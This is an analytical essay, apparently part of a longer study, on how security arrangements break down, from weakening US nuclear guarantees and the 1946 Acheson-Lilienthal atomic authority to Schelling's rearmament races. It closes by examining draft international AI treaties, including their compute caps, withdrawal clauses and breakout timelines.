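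Losing inspections has had a milder effect on the nuclear powers. The United States went without them for almost six years before New START expired, and without Russian data for the last three, yet it did not add warheads in response. It could still watch silos, bases and submarines from space, and it had years of inspection records to help interpret what it saw. Those records become less useful as Russia replaces its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in outside estimates to keep falling, and it will become harder to distinguish a Russian force that stays within the old limits from one that exceeds them.

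## Doubts about American nuclear protection

The United States and Russia still had large nuclear arsenals when New START expired. Most American allies, by contrast, forgo nuclear weapons in return for a promise that the United States would use its own to defend them, an arrangement called extended deterrence. Britain and France are allies that built their own. Since 2025 many allies have openly doubted the American promise, which makes them the closest present example of states losing faith in a protector.

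Ford (2026) recalls in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence* that Europeans repeatedly asked during the Cold War whether Washington would risk an American city to save a European one. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, later estimated that it took only a 5% chance of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but a 95% chance to reassure the Europeans.

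A rough calculation supports him. Let *q* be the chance that the United States retaliates, *G* what the attacker gains if it doesn't, and *L* what the attacker loses if it does. The attacker can expect to lose by attacking when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *G*. If *L* is twenty times *G*, a *q* of about 5% is enough to deter an attack. The ally needs a much higher *q* to feel safe, because it suffers the war whenever deterrence fails. So the American promise can lose a good deal of credibility, and allies can become badly frightened, before an attack becomes tempting. The calculation is less reassuring about small land grabs, since few people would expect a nuclear response to one.

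### How far a protector resembles a ruler

A nuclear protector resembles a central authority more than an arms-limitation treaty does, because its clients rely on it for part of their defence and could not replace that part quickly. It also gives them less reason to arm against each other. Japan's colonial rule left bitter memories in South Korea, for example, but both countries have relied on American forces.

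| | Empire | Arms-limitation treaty | Nuclear protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members receive | Protection and law | Limits on rivals, and often information | A promise to fight for them |
| What they give up | Armies of their own | Weapons above the limit | Nuclear weapons, but not armies |
| What they can seize when it ends | Arms depots and factories | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Whether it can come back | Rarely | Only if members negotiate again | Yes, since the protector survives |

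The resemblance is weakest in the second and third rows. An ally that loses American protection still has a government, a border, a treasury and an army. The American bombs stored in Europe are under American guard and have code locks, so there is no equivalent of the Yugoslav depots. The main threats also come from outside the alliances, whereas the groups Posen studied feared each other.

### What Washington has changed

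American statements have changed more than American deployments. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott 2026) cites President Trump's ambiguous remarks about NATO's defence commitments and his threat to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. It also reports that in October 2026 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, including early warnings of ballistic missiles. Ukraine is not a treaty ally, but any country that depends on American warnings could conclude that it might lose them too.

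The United States has about 80,000 troops in Europe. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) cites a September NBC report that the Pentagon had drawn up options for removing a third to a half of them. By mid-November, allies expected to lose only about 5,000. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) attributes the change to higher European defence spending and the Pentagon's need for European bases in its war with Iran. The decision rests with Trump. Congress had set a floor of 76,000 troops, with exceptions, but Großwald notes that it applied only to funds for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September.

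Posen doubted security guarantees partly because outsiders seldom have much at stake. Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, argued in October that the Americans do have a stake, saying that "the US is in Europe because it benefits the US". That is some reassurance, but an interest in bases for a war in the Middle East may not outlast the war, and it is a poor reason to risk a nuclear attack on an American city.

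Washington has not withdrawn its nuclear guarantee to Europe. Under a Pentagon plan called NATO 3.0, Europeans would take over most of their conventional defence while the guarantee remained. European officers are taking charge of all three of NATO's joint force commands. Fix and Fiott explain that NATO's top military post is harder to hand over because the American general who holds it also commands American forces in Europe, and so connects NATO's nuclear planning to the American chain of command.

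The nuclear arrangements could even expand. In June, Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were discussing a larger role in them (ABC News, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*, 2026). But an unnamed source told the Financial Times that no agreement to put American weapons in more countries was imminent (Höller, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, 2026).

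### The French and British offer

France has offered its neighbours nuclear cooperation before. The French research institute Ifri (2026) finds that the idea that France's vital interests extend into Europe goes back to a 1972 policy paper, and that French attempts at dialogue after the Cold War often achieved little. In 2020 President Emmanuel Macron invited other countries to join French nuclear exercises, again with little result.

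In July 2025 Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both (UK government, *Northwood Declaration*, 2025). Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with anyone except the United States, according to IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), and France had never said it could coordinate with anyone.

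Macron (2026) announced a policy of "forward deterrence" on 2 March 2026 in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*. The policy lets allies join French nuclear exercises, support them with conventional forces and temporarily host French aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Macron also ordered an increase in the number of warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, and said that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, which was then about 290 warheads.

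By October ten countries had joined France's nuclear deterrence initiative: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. That month British Typhoons took part in a simulated French nuclear mission (EconoTimes (2026), in *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners*). In November France and Sweden held their first joint exercise under the initiative, using no nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg (2026), in *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*).

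France is a limited substitute for the United States. Macron ruled out sharing the decision to use the weapons and refused to give a guarantee "in the strict sense", arguing that a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and make France easier to predict. French officials think their deterrent may be more credible than the American one because their neighbours' security matters more to Paris than to Washington. That is plausible for Germany but less so for Estonia. The three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, are outside the project, according to Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026). France's defence ministry says in *La dissuasion nucléaire française* that the vital interests France would defend extend beyond the participating countries, but it deliberately leaves their limits vague.

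The offer also depends on who governs France. Macron cannot stand in the presidential election due in 2027 and cannot bind his successor. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the French policy can succeed only if NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continue. British weapons don't end this dependence on the United States, because Britain's submarines carry missiles from a stock that the United States maintains. For now France and Britain can add to American protection, but there is no good evidence that they could replace it.

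### Talk, hedging and actual arming

Germany and Poland have mostly looked for additional protection. In February 2025, shortly before he became Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz called for talks with Britain and France about nuclear protection. A nuclear-capable French Rafale has since visited the Nörvenich air base near Cologne (Höller (2026), in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*). Germany promised in the 1990 treaty on its reunification not to make or possess nuclear weapons, and it has not moved to change that.

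Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, went further in March 2025, telling parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons. But Poland has no known weapons programme. It has joined the French project and is discussing a larger role in the American one, and the Pentagon has named it a pillar of NATO 3.0, according to Olech (2026) in *NATO 3.0 is taking shape*.

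South Korea has the strongest public support for a bomb. Gallup Korea interviewed 1,001 adults between 25 and 27 August 2026 and found 65% in favour of nuclear weapons and 30% against. Kim Da-un (2026), for the news site iNews24, reports majority support among backers of both main parties, at 78% for the conservative opposition and 60% for the governing Democrats. The Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026) notes that just before the poll, the United States had heavily scaled back the allies' main annual exercise on Trump's orders. This may not explain the result, because Gallup Korea had found about the same level of support in 2013, after a North Korean nuclear test. Only 39% in the 2026 poll thought that the North might start a war, so many people who want the bomb don't seem to expect an attack.

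Hedging means acquiring the ability to build nuclear weapons later without deciding to build them. In May 2026 South Korea published a plan for at least three nuclear-powered submarines, the first to launch in the mid-2030s. They would carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. The submarines alone are a weak hedge, but they give Seoul another reason to want its own enrichment plant, which could later make bomb material. After a summit in October 2025, Washington agreed to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. According to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), the government has repeatedly said it does not intend to build nuclear weapons, partly because of the threat of sanctions.

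Only France, which was already a nuclear power, has ordered more nuclear weapons among these countries. Macron gave several reasons, including better missile defences and the chance that France's adversaries would act together, so American unreliability was at most one cause.

### Whether weaker protection makes allies arm

Posen's reasoning suggests that client states will arm as their protection weakens, and that this will alarm their neighbours. The first part fits what has happened with conventional forces. Fix and Fiott report that European governments have placed urgent orders to replace what the Americans may remove. It has not yet come true for nuclear weapons, since no ally without them is known to have started making one.

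The history of South Korea helps explain why. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops, and President Park Chung Hee then began a secret nuclear weapons programme, much as Posen would expect. Washington found out and threatened the alliance and South Korea's access to nuclear technology. Park joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant soon afterwards. The United States could stop him because South Korea still depended on the alliance and on that access.

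In a survey of 1,207 Americans, 71% opposed South Korea developing nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026). If South Korea started building a bomb, it would risk losing American protection before the bomb was ready, when it would need protection most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a further deterrent, because inspectors might detect the work and a member that wants to leave must give three months' notice. South Korea gets about 30% of its electricity from nuclear reactors and imports their uranium, so suppliers could punish it quickly. But the treaty offers no protection, and it would probably restrain a country much less if that country believed its survival was at stake.

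A substitute protector also gives countries less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) identifies preventing proliferation as one aim of the French policy. South Korea has no equivalent of France nearby, which may be why the debate about a national bomb is louder there than in Germany. North Korea's arsenal is another reason.

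There is little evidence on whether a country's nuclear build-up alarms its neighbours. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports an American survey which suggests that if either Japan or South Korea acquired nuclear weapons, support for doing the same could rise rapidly in the other. This is the spiral that Posen describes, but it is still hypothetical. In Europe, France's build-up attracted its neighbours instead of frightening them, because they expect French weapons to be aimed at somebody else. Russia has more reason for alarm. Dispersing French nuclear-capable jets across Europe serves a defensive purpose by making them harder to destroy, but it can also bring them closer to Russia. France also now keeps the size of its arsenal secret, so Russian planners may assume it is large.

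### Gradual weakening and sudden collapse

The slow weakening of American protection has so far produced much less of a scramble than Posen expected from a sudden collapse. Allies have had time to buy weapons, look for other protectors and press Washington to change its mind, and the smaller troop cut suggests that pressure sometimes works. The remaining protection deters attackers and restrains the allies, and its sudden disappearance would end both effects at once.

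Fearon's argument about shifting power supports the opposite view, since it implies that an ally should arm while American forces still protect it, not after they have left. Hedging is a cautious version of this. Allies may be holding back only because they think they can still arm in time. If several of them decided together that they could not, the calm of 2025 and 2026 would be a poor guide to what followed.

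American allies might also have less warning than the slow pace of troop withdrawals suggests. Moving tens of thousands of soldiers takes months or years, but extended deterrence depends on what people believe the American president would do, and that belief could collapse in a day if Russia attacked a Baltic state and the United States did nothing. South Korea would then want its own nuclear deterrent immediately, but would probably need many months to build one, even with a well-prepared hedge.

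## The 1946 plan for an atomic authority that might fail

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, five consultants to the US State Department proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous atomic plants. They also planned for its "complete or partial collapse" by trying to settle in advance who would hold what. Governments never set up the authority, so these precautions went untested.

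Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of consultants that wrote it. One of the consultants, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs.

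### An owner instead of an inspector

Under a simpler plan, nations would have run their own atomic industries, promised not to make bombs, and admitted inspectors. The consultants thought this would fail. The same uranium mine can supply a power station or a bomb factory, so inspectors would have to establish what the mine's owner intended. Jervis later described this problem of indistinguishability.

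The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the refineries and the plants that produced material suitable for bombs, and hold the stockpiles. In the report's words, it would be "not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A nation that opened its own uranium mine would break the law whatever it meant to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have to find the mine.

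Nations and private companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors and, within a few years, some power stations. The authority would lease them the fuel. It would also study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a new discovery made a permitted activity dangerous. The consultants expected this research to attract better scientists than a police force could, and they thought scientists who worked alongside national laboratories would be hard to deceive.

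### Precautions against collapse

Every plant the authority owned would stand on some nation's territory, and the consultants admitted that the authority could not defend a plant against a powerful host. A United Nations guard could be little more than a token. At the time, all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The consultants' main safeguard was to have the authority build similar plants in other countries and spread its stockpiles among them. If one nation then seized what was on its soil, the others could take over what was on theirs, and the first would have gained little.

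The consultants wanted the authority's charter to specify this balance. Countries would receive production plants on strategic grounds, even if others needed the electricity more, but each host could choose the site within its borders. Negotiators would face a similar choice about where to place AI infrastructure.

This arrangement gives each host country everything it needs to rearm. The alternative is to divide those means among countries, as happened by accident when the Soviet Union collapsed and Ukraine held warheads while Moscow held the codes. Dividing them makes seizure less useful, but a country with a complete set is better protected if another country cheats. The consultants chose complete sets, which did little for countries too small to host a plant. They also did not say how to count allies. If the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had received equal plants, Moscow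 could reasonably have considered itself outnumbered two to one.

The other precautions were meant to make seized property less useful. The authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as was economical, and would dilute or "denature" them where possible. Denaturing means mixing the explosive form of an element with another form that ordinary chemistry cannot remove. This works well for uranium, because reversing it requires a separation plant. The consultants were too hopeful about plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from plutonium that it described as reactor-grade.

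Plant design would help too. A reactor makes new bomb material when uranium or thorium inside it absorbs neutrons, so fixed iron or lead parts would fill any space in the licensed power reactors where either metal could be inserted. Research reactors would run at such low power that even a dozen in one country could not produce enough material for a bomb programme.

With these measures in place, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report estimates that a nation that seized its plants would need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. During that time, everyone would know what it had done. The consultants thought the public would respond only to danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", and soldiers marching into an international plant would be such a signal. The groups in Posen's account, by contrast, had to judge their neighbours from barricades and rumours.

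The consultants expected the other nations to respond to the alarm by taking over their own plants and preparing for atomic war, alone or together. Their plan therefore would not prevent a scramble if the authority collapsed, but it was meant to ensure that the rivals would start from equal positions and would all know that the race had begun.

The 1946 plan covered people in less detail than plants. Some of the authority's scientists would have worked on explosives, and after a collapse they could have taken that knowledge home, much as Punjab's veterans took their military training back to their villages. Even if countries had equal plants, one whose engineers had built bombs before would have had an advantage over one whose engineers had not.

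### Who would be safe during the transition

The balance would take years to build. Until then the plan favoured the United States, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report used this to reassure American readers. The authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, and finally explosives. Acheson's committee pointed out that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the authority began work, and it set no date for stopping. Some American plants would stay where they were throughout. If the plan collapsed partway through, the report said, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

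The plan's main drawback for Washington was having to disclose information. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The consultants thought this acceptable because they expected the American monopoly to erode within five to twenty years anyway. The monopoly ended sooner, when the Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested a bomb in August 1949.

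The promise that reassured Americans gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and give up its uranium early on, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. If the plan had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and its head start on a bomb. This is close to Fearon's commitment problem, since the Americans could not prove that they would carry out the later steps once they had benefited from the earlier ones. If the order had been reversed, the United States would have had to give up its bombs without proof that the Soviet Union would then carry out its own steps.

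### Baruch's changes and the failed talks

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 kept international control of dangerous activities but relaxed the demand that the authority own every mine. Baruch's main addition was a demand that violators face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

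Acheson thought Baruch's penalties added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. If a great power seized its plants, any serious punishment would mean war, and a voting rule could not make other countries fight. That was why the consultants had relied on the warning a seizure would give. Baruch could reply that a warning is of little use if nobody has agreed to act on it, but he did not propose a force that could carry out the penalties.

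Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls would come later. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

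An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that a more generous American offer would also have failed, because the Soviets were too mistrustful and domestic politics would have kept any American government from sharing the bomb without conditions. The essay cites Britain, which had helped develop the bomb and had wartime agreements promising it a share of the results. The United States shut it out anyway, and Britain had to build its own. Britain's experience is good evidence about American politics but weaker evidence about whether Stalin would have accepted a different sequence. Still, he was already building a bomb and had little reason to stop while only his rival had one.

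### Schelling's race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in his 1962 essay "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" that disarmament changes military potential without eliminating it, because people still know how to make weapons and still have factories. Countries without weapons can therefore still deter each other, and the balance between them depends on how fast each can rearm.

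He developed the point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), parts of which appear in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026). If neither side had nuclear weapons, the side that expected to get the first few dozen megatons would expect to dominate the other. Each side's nuclear plants would be the one target that mattered, like the king in chess, and commandos or ordinary explosives might be enough to destroy them. A country could win the war by rearming first.

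A small calculation shows what decides such a race. The numbers and the formula are illustrative and do not come from Schelling. Suppose country A starts to rearm first. Its lead over country B is

lead = *T*_B + *d* − *T*_A

Here *T*_A and *T*_B are the months each country needs to make its first usable weapons, and *d* is the delay before B notices and starts too. Suppose A needs a lead of more than two months to build enough bombs to wreck B's plants or force B to surrender.

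| Situation | *T*_A | *T*_B | Delay (*d*) | A's lead | Months left to stop A after B notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal plants, open seizure | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A is faster, open seizure | 9 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Equal plants, secret start | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A is faster, secret start | 9 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Both very fast, open seizure | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A gets a decisive lead in the three middle cases. In the second row, B loses even though it sees everything and reacts at once. If B knows this beforehand, it has a reason to prepare secretly or to sabotage A's plants during a crisis, even if it wants only safety. B could win by starting first, but only if A took more than five months to notice.

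The calculation also shows that the 1946 precautions would have different effects. Spreading the plants evenly reduces the difference between *T*_A and *T*_B, and the alarm reduces *d*. Slow, diluted materials give somebody time to stop A, as a comparison of the first and last rows shows. But if they delay both countries equally, A's lead stays the same, unless they also slow the production of later bombs. The consultants' year of warning therefore matters only if some country is prepared to use it.

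Schelling (2009) returned to the subject when abolition became popular again, arguing in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that "having the bomb" means having a schedule of how many weapons a government could make and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. India might need only a few weeks to make new ones after disarming. On this view, a formally disarmed country might still be able to make weapons far faster than its neighbours.

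He predicted that former nuclear powers would keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of rival plants to attack. The first country to get a few weapons might use them on an enemy's plants, or demand that the enemy admit inspectors and surrender. A country could take any of these steps in self-defence. He concluded that it "would be a nervous world". He mentioned one milder possibility, a "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would build small deterrent forces while the inspectors from the disarmament period kept watching.

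Some analysts would deliberately keep the capacity to rearm as a deterrent, which a Hudson Institute study calls "countervailing reconstitution". Acton (2016) observes that this idea relies on the same self-help arguments that people normally use against disarmament. The equilibrium could be hard to maintain. New Paradigms Forum's *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* warns that countries might compete to rebuild faster, which would shrink the figures in the last column of the table. They would also have to protect a few facilities whose loss could halt the whole effort, and with several countries involved, one country's decision to rearm could lead the others to do the same.

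### Whether a disarmed world would panic

Schelling's critics think he imagines a world without nuclear weapons but with today's politics. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) argues that great powers would disarm only after improving their relations and agreeing on strong enforcement. In that world, a violator would face a swift conventional attack, so it would have less to gain by rearming, and its rivals would have less reason to panic. Bollfrass also doubts that a handful of bombs could win a war. Following Ward Wilson, he notes that burning Atlanta did not end the American Civil War, which ended when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat.

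The historical point is the weaker part of his reply. A few nuclear weapons might not destroy an army, but they could destroy the plants where a rival was trying to build its own nuclear weapons. His argument about enforcement is stronger, because the consultants were vague about how the year of warning would be used, and conventional forces could use it. Schelling doubted that an international force would succeed. Containing a large country would not stop it from rearming at home, so the force would have to invade or threaten nuclear attack, and few would believe the threat.

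Harald Müller (2017), in *Icon off the mark*, disputes Schelling's claim that a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a freezer or at the bottom of a well. He argues that no government would leave such material unguarded, and that guards, fences and experts practising their work would give it away to inspectors. He also argues that governments afraid of war would stop disarming at perhaps 50 or a few hundred warheads and never reach zero.

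Müller is probably right that a whole rearmament programme would be harder to hide than a small stock of bomb material. But a hidden stock would shorten rearmament considerably, so inspectors would have to account for all the material a country had made before it disarmed. That would have been feasible in 1946, when only the United States had produced bomb material in quantity. It is much harder now that several countries have produced tonnes of it over decades.

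Both critics describe a disarmed world in which relations are good and inspectors have access, and they explain convincingly why countries might not cheat there. But if the authority collapsed because relations had broken down, trust and inspections could disappear together, and Schelling's nervous world would be a better guide. How much better depends on whether national armies would still act against the first country to rearm.

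### The danger of a strong centre

An authority strong enough to punish a great power would create a different problem. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He reasoned that states can hand over their security only to a centre able to protect them, and that the more powerful and mutually threatening the states are, the stronger the centre has to be. But a stronger centre is also more valuable to control and more dangerous in a rival's hands, so each state has more reason to struggle for it.

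Schelling had reached a similar conclusion about an international force able to defeat any combination of nations. He called such a force a form of world government and thought that if it became despotic enough to impose its decisions, some people would have to "start plotting civil war".

Nobody has tested Waltz's claim on a world government, but the fight over Iraq's interior ministry followed the same logic. His argument also implies that states could start preparing before the authority had much power, since a state that waited might find a rival already in charge.

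The consultants' authority would have avoided part of this danger because it had no army to capture. Its plants, stockpiles and explosives research would still have been worth controlling, and nations would probably have competed over who staffed it and where it built its facilities. But no nation could have used it to conquer another that had similar plants at home. Without an army, though, the authority could have done little except raise the alarm if a great power seized its plants.

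## How a global AI agreement could end

Governments have not created an authority over AI like the one the 1946 consultants proposed for atomic energy. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have so far agreed to little more than further talks. Their officials held AI talks in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After a summit in Washington that month, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold another dialogue in November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Just before the summit, President Trump said that both countries opposed AI guardrails and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

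Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). American officials were less definite. Trump said the two would work out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026)). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). At the same talks, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects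 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. They can publish assessments and bring governments together, but they cannot inspect a data centre or punish anyone. A 2024 Council of Europe treaty binds the countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights and leaves out national defence. None of these arrangements limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. If they ended, no country would lose protection against another country's AI, and there would be nothing to seize, so any account of how a stronger regime might end has to rely on proposals for one.

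### What the most detailed draft would limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and they accept that governments are not yet willing to adopt such a treaty. Their draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, so the draft limits compute, the computing power used in training.

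The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep running models they had already trained, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

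Within 120 days, members would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner just below the threshold could not easily break the ban. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Without these restrictions, the compute limit would soon do little to constrain AI abilities, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year.

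### Who would hold the chips, records and expertise

A Coalition Technical Body would carry out the monitoring but own very little of what it monitored. Data centres and chip factories would stay where they were. Privately owned data centres would remain private, though all data centres would have inspectors, cameras and power meters inside. Developers would keep their models, but the technical body could demand copies of those trained under its supervision.

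The technical body would keep a register of chips, which members would update every 90 days, and would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Both governments would therefore have their own copies of the main records, but other members would have no right to copies. Researchers would stay in their home countries, where national agencies would track them and American and Chinese officials could interview them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

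The draft is closer to the inspection scheme that the 1946 consultants rejected than to the plan they proposed. It shares that scheme's weakness, because the same chips can lawfully run an old model or unlawfully train a new one. The draft also doesn't try to balance the chips among members, as the consultants wanted to do with atomic plants.

Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member with credible evidence could act, and the others would promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would review the action afterwards.

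The council would decide by consensus, so it could not find either of the two strongest members in violation without that member's agreement. It could not even order a surprise inspection of a Chinese site if China objected. A small country would face something like an authority, but those two would still be in anarchy with each other, since each would have to enforce the agreement against the other by itself.

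### Leaving with twelve months' notice

The draft agreement has no end date. A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues take from earlier arms-control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would help inspectors certify that it could not build or run dangerous AI after leaving. It would have to disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or send them abroad to a place the council approved. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond anything they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. After the member left, other members could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

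A country that withdrew on these terms could lose most of its modern chip industry as well as its AI data centres, because the draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better as advanced. That includes chips in phones and many cars. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would gain nothing by leaving this way. The article would mainly help a government that wanted to leave for some other reason and needed to reassure the remaining members. It would also make a refusal obvious, since a member that gave notice but kept its chips would be in breach.

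But the article is weakest against China and the United States, the two members that matter most. Under the draft, if either gave notice, it would keep its seat and its veto on the council that has to approve where its chips go. The article also covers only chips and machinery, not researchers, stored models or the records a departing member has already received.

In their notes, Scher and colleagues list stronger safeguards that they left out of the treaty text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or members could put important infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. Members would then rely on the host to act, rather than on the leaver's promise to hand over its chips. But a host that both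 great powers trusted might be too weak to refuse either of them, and it might want to keep the chips. Shutdown switches would be quicker, but either government might be tempted to use them in an unrelated crisis.

### Finke's shorter agreement

Finke considers a looser agreement among NATO members and China. It would cap the compute used in training but would not stop progress in algorithms, and no member could shut down another's chips. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

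None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies what conditions would make its limits unnecessary. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending theirs, including a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), but leave the details open. Finke proposes an agreement that would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they had agreed on any limits. Finke would impose the limits first because AI changes much faster than the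 ozone layer.

Under the Scher draft, only the United States and China acting together could permanently loosen the limits, so either country could keep them in force. Under Finke's design, by contrast, a single member could end the limits by refusing both the new conditions and an extension, although Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead.

A cap on training compute without limits on research would also become less effective over time. If training kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after five years would achieve what would have required about 243 times as much compute at the start. Members could build far more capable AI without breaking the agreement, and the limits might matter little by the time they ended.

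Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to complete, and the fastest plan for a much larger, gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. To stay ahead, members would therefore need to be free to train larger models within about four months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

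Finke's short notice period protects a member that needs to respond to an outsider, while the long one in the Scher draft protects the remaining members by giving them time to disarm the one that is leaving.

### From notice to breakout

To compare the designs, suppose the departing member has 100,000 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power. It could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and 10²⁷ in about four months, if we scale up the figures Scher and colleagues give for 16 chips. In the table, a run of 10²⁷ operations counts as a breakout. This threshold is only illustrative, because nobody knows how large a run would produce superintelligence, or whether a larger run alone would be enough.

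| Months after notice | Scher draft, leaver complies | Scher draft, leaver keeps its chips | Finke's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors start to remove or disable chips | Leaver expels inspectors and starts training | Cap still applies, but leaver can prepare data, code and buildings |
| 4 | Removal continues | Run finishes, unless others have stopped it | Cap no longer applies, and training starts |
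| 8 | Removal continues | Leaver may be training a successor | Run finishes |
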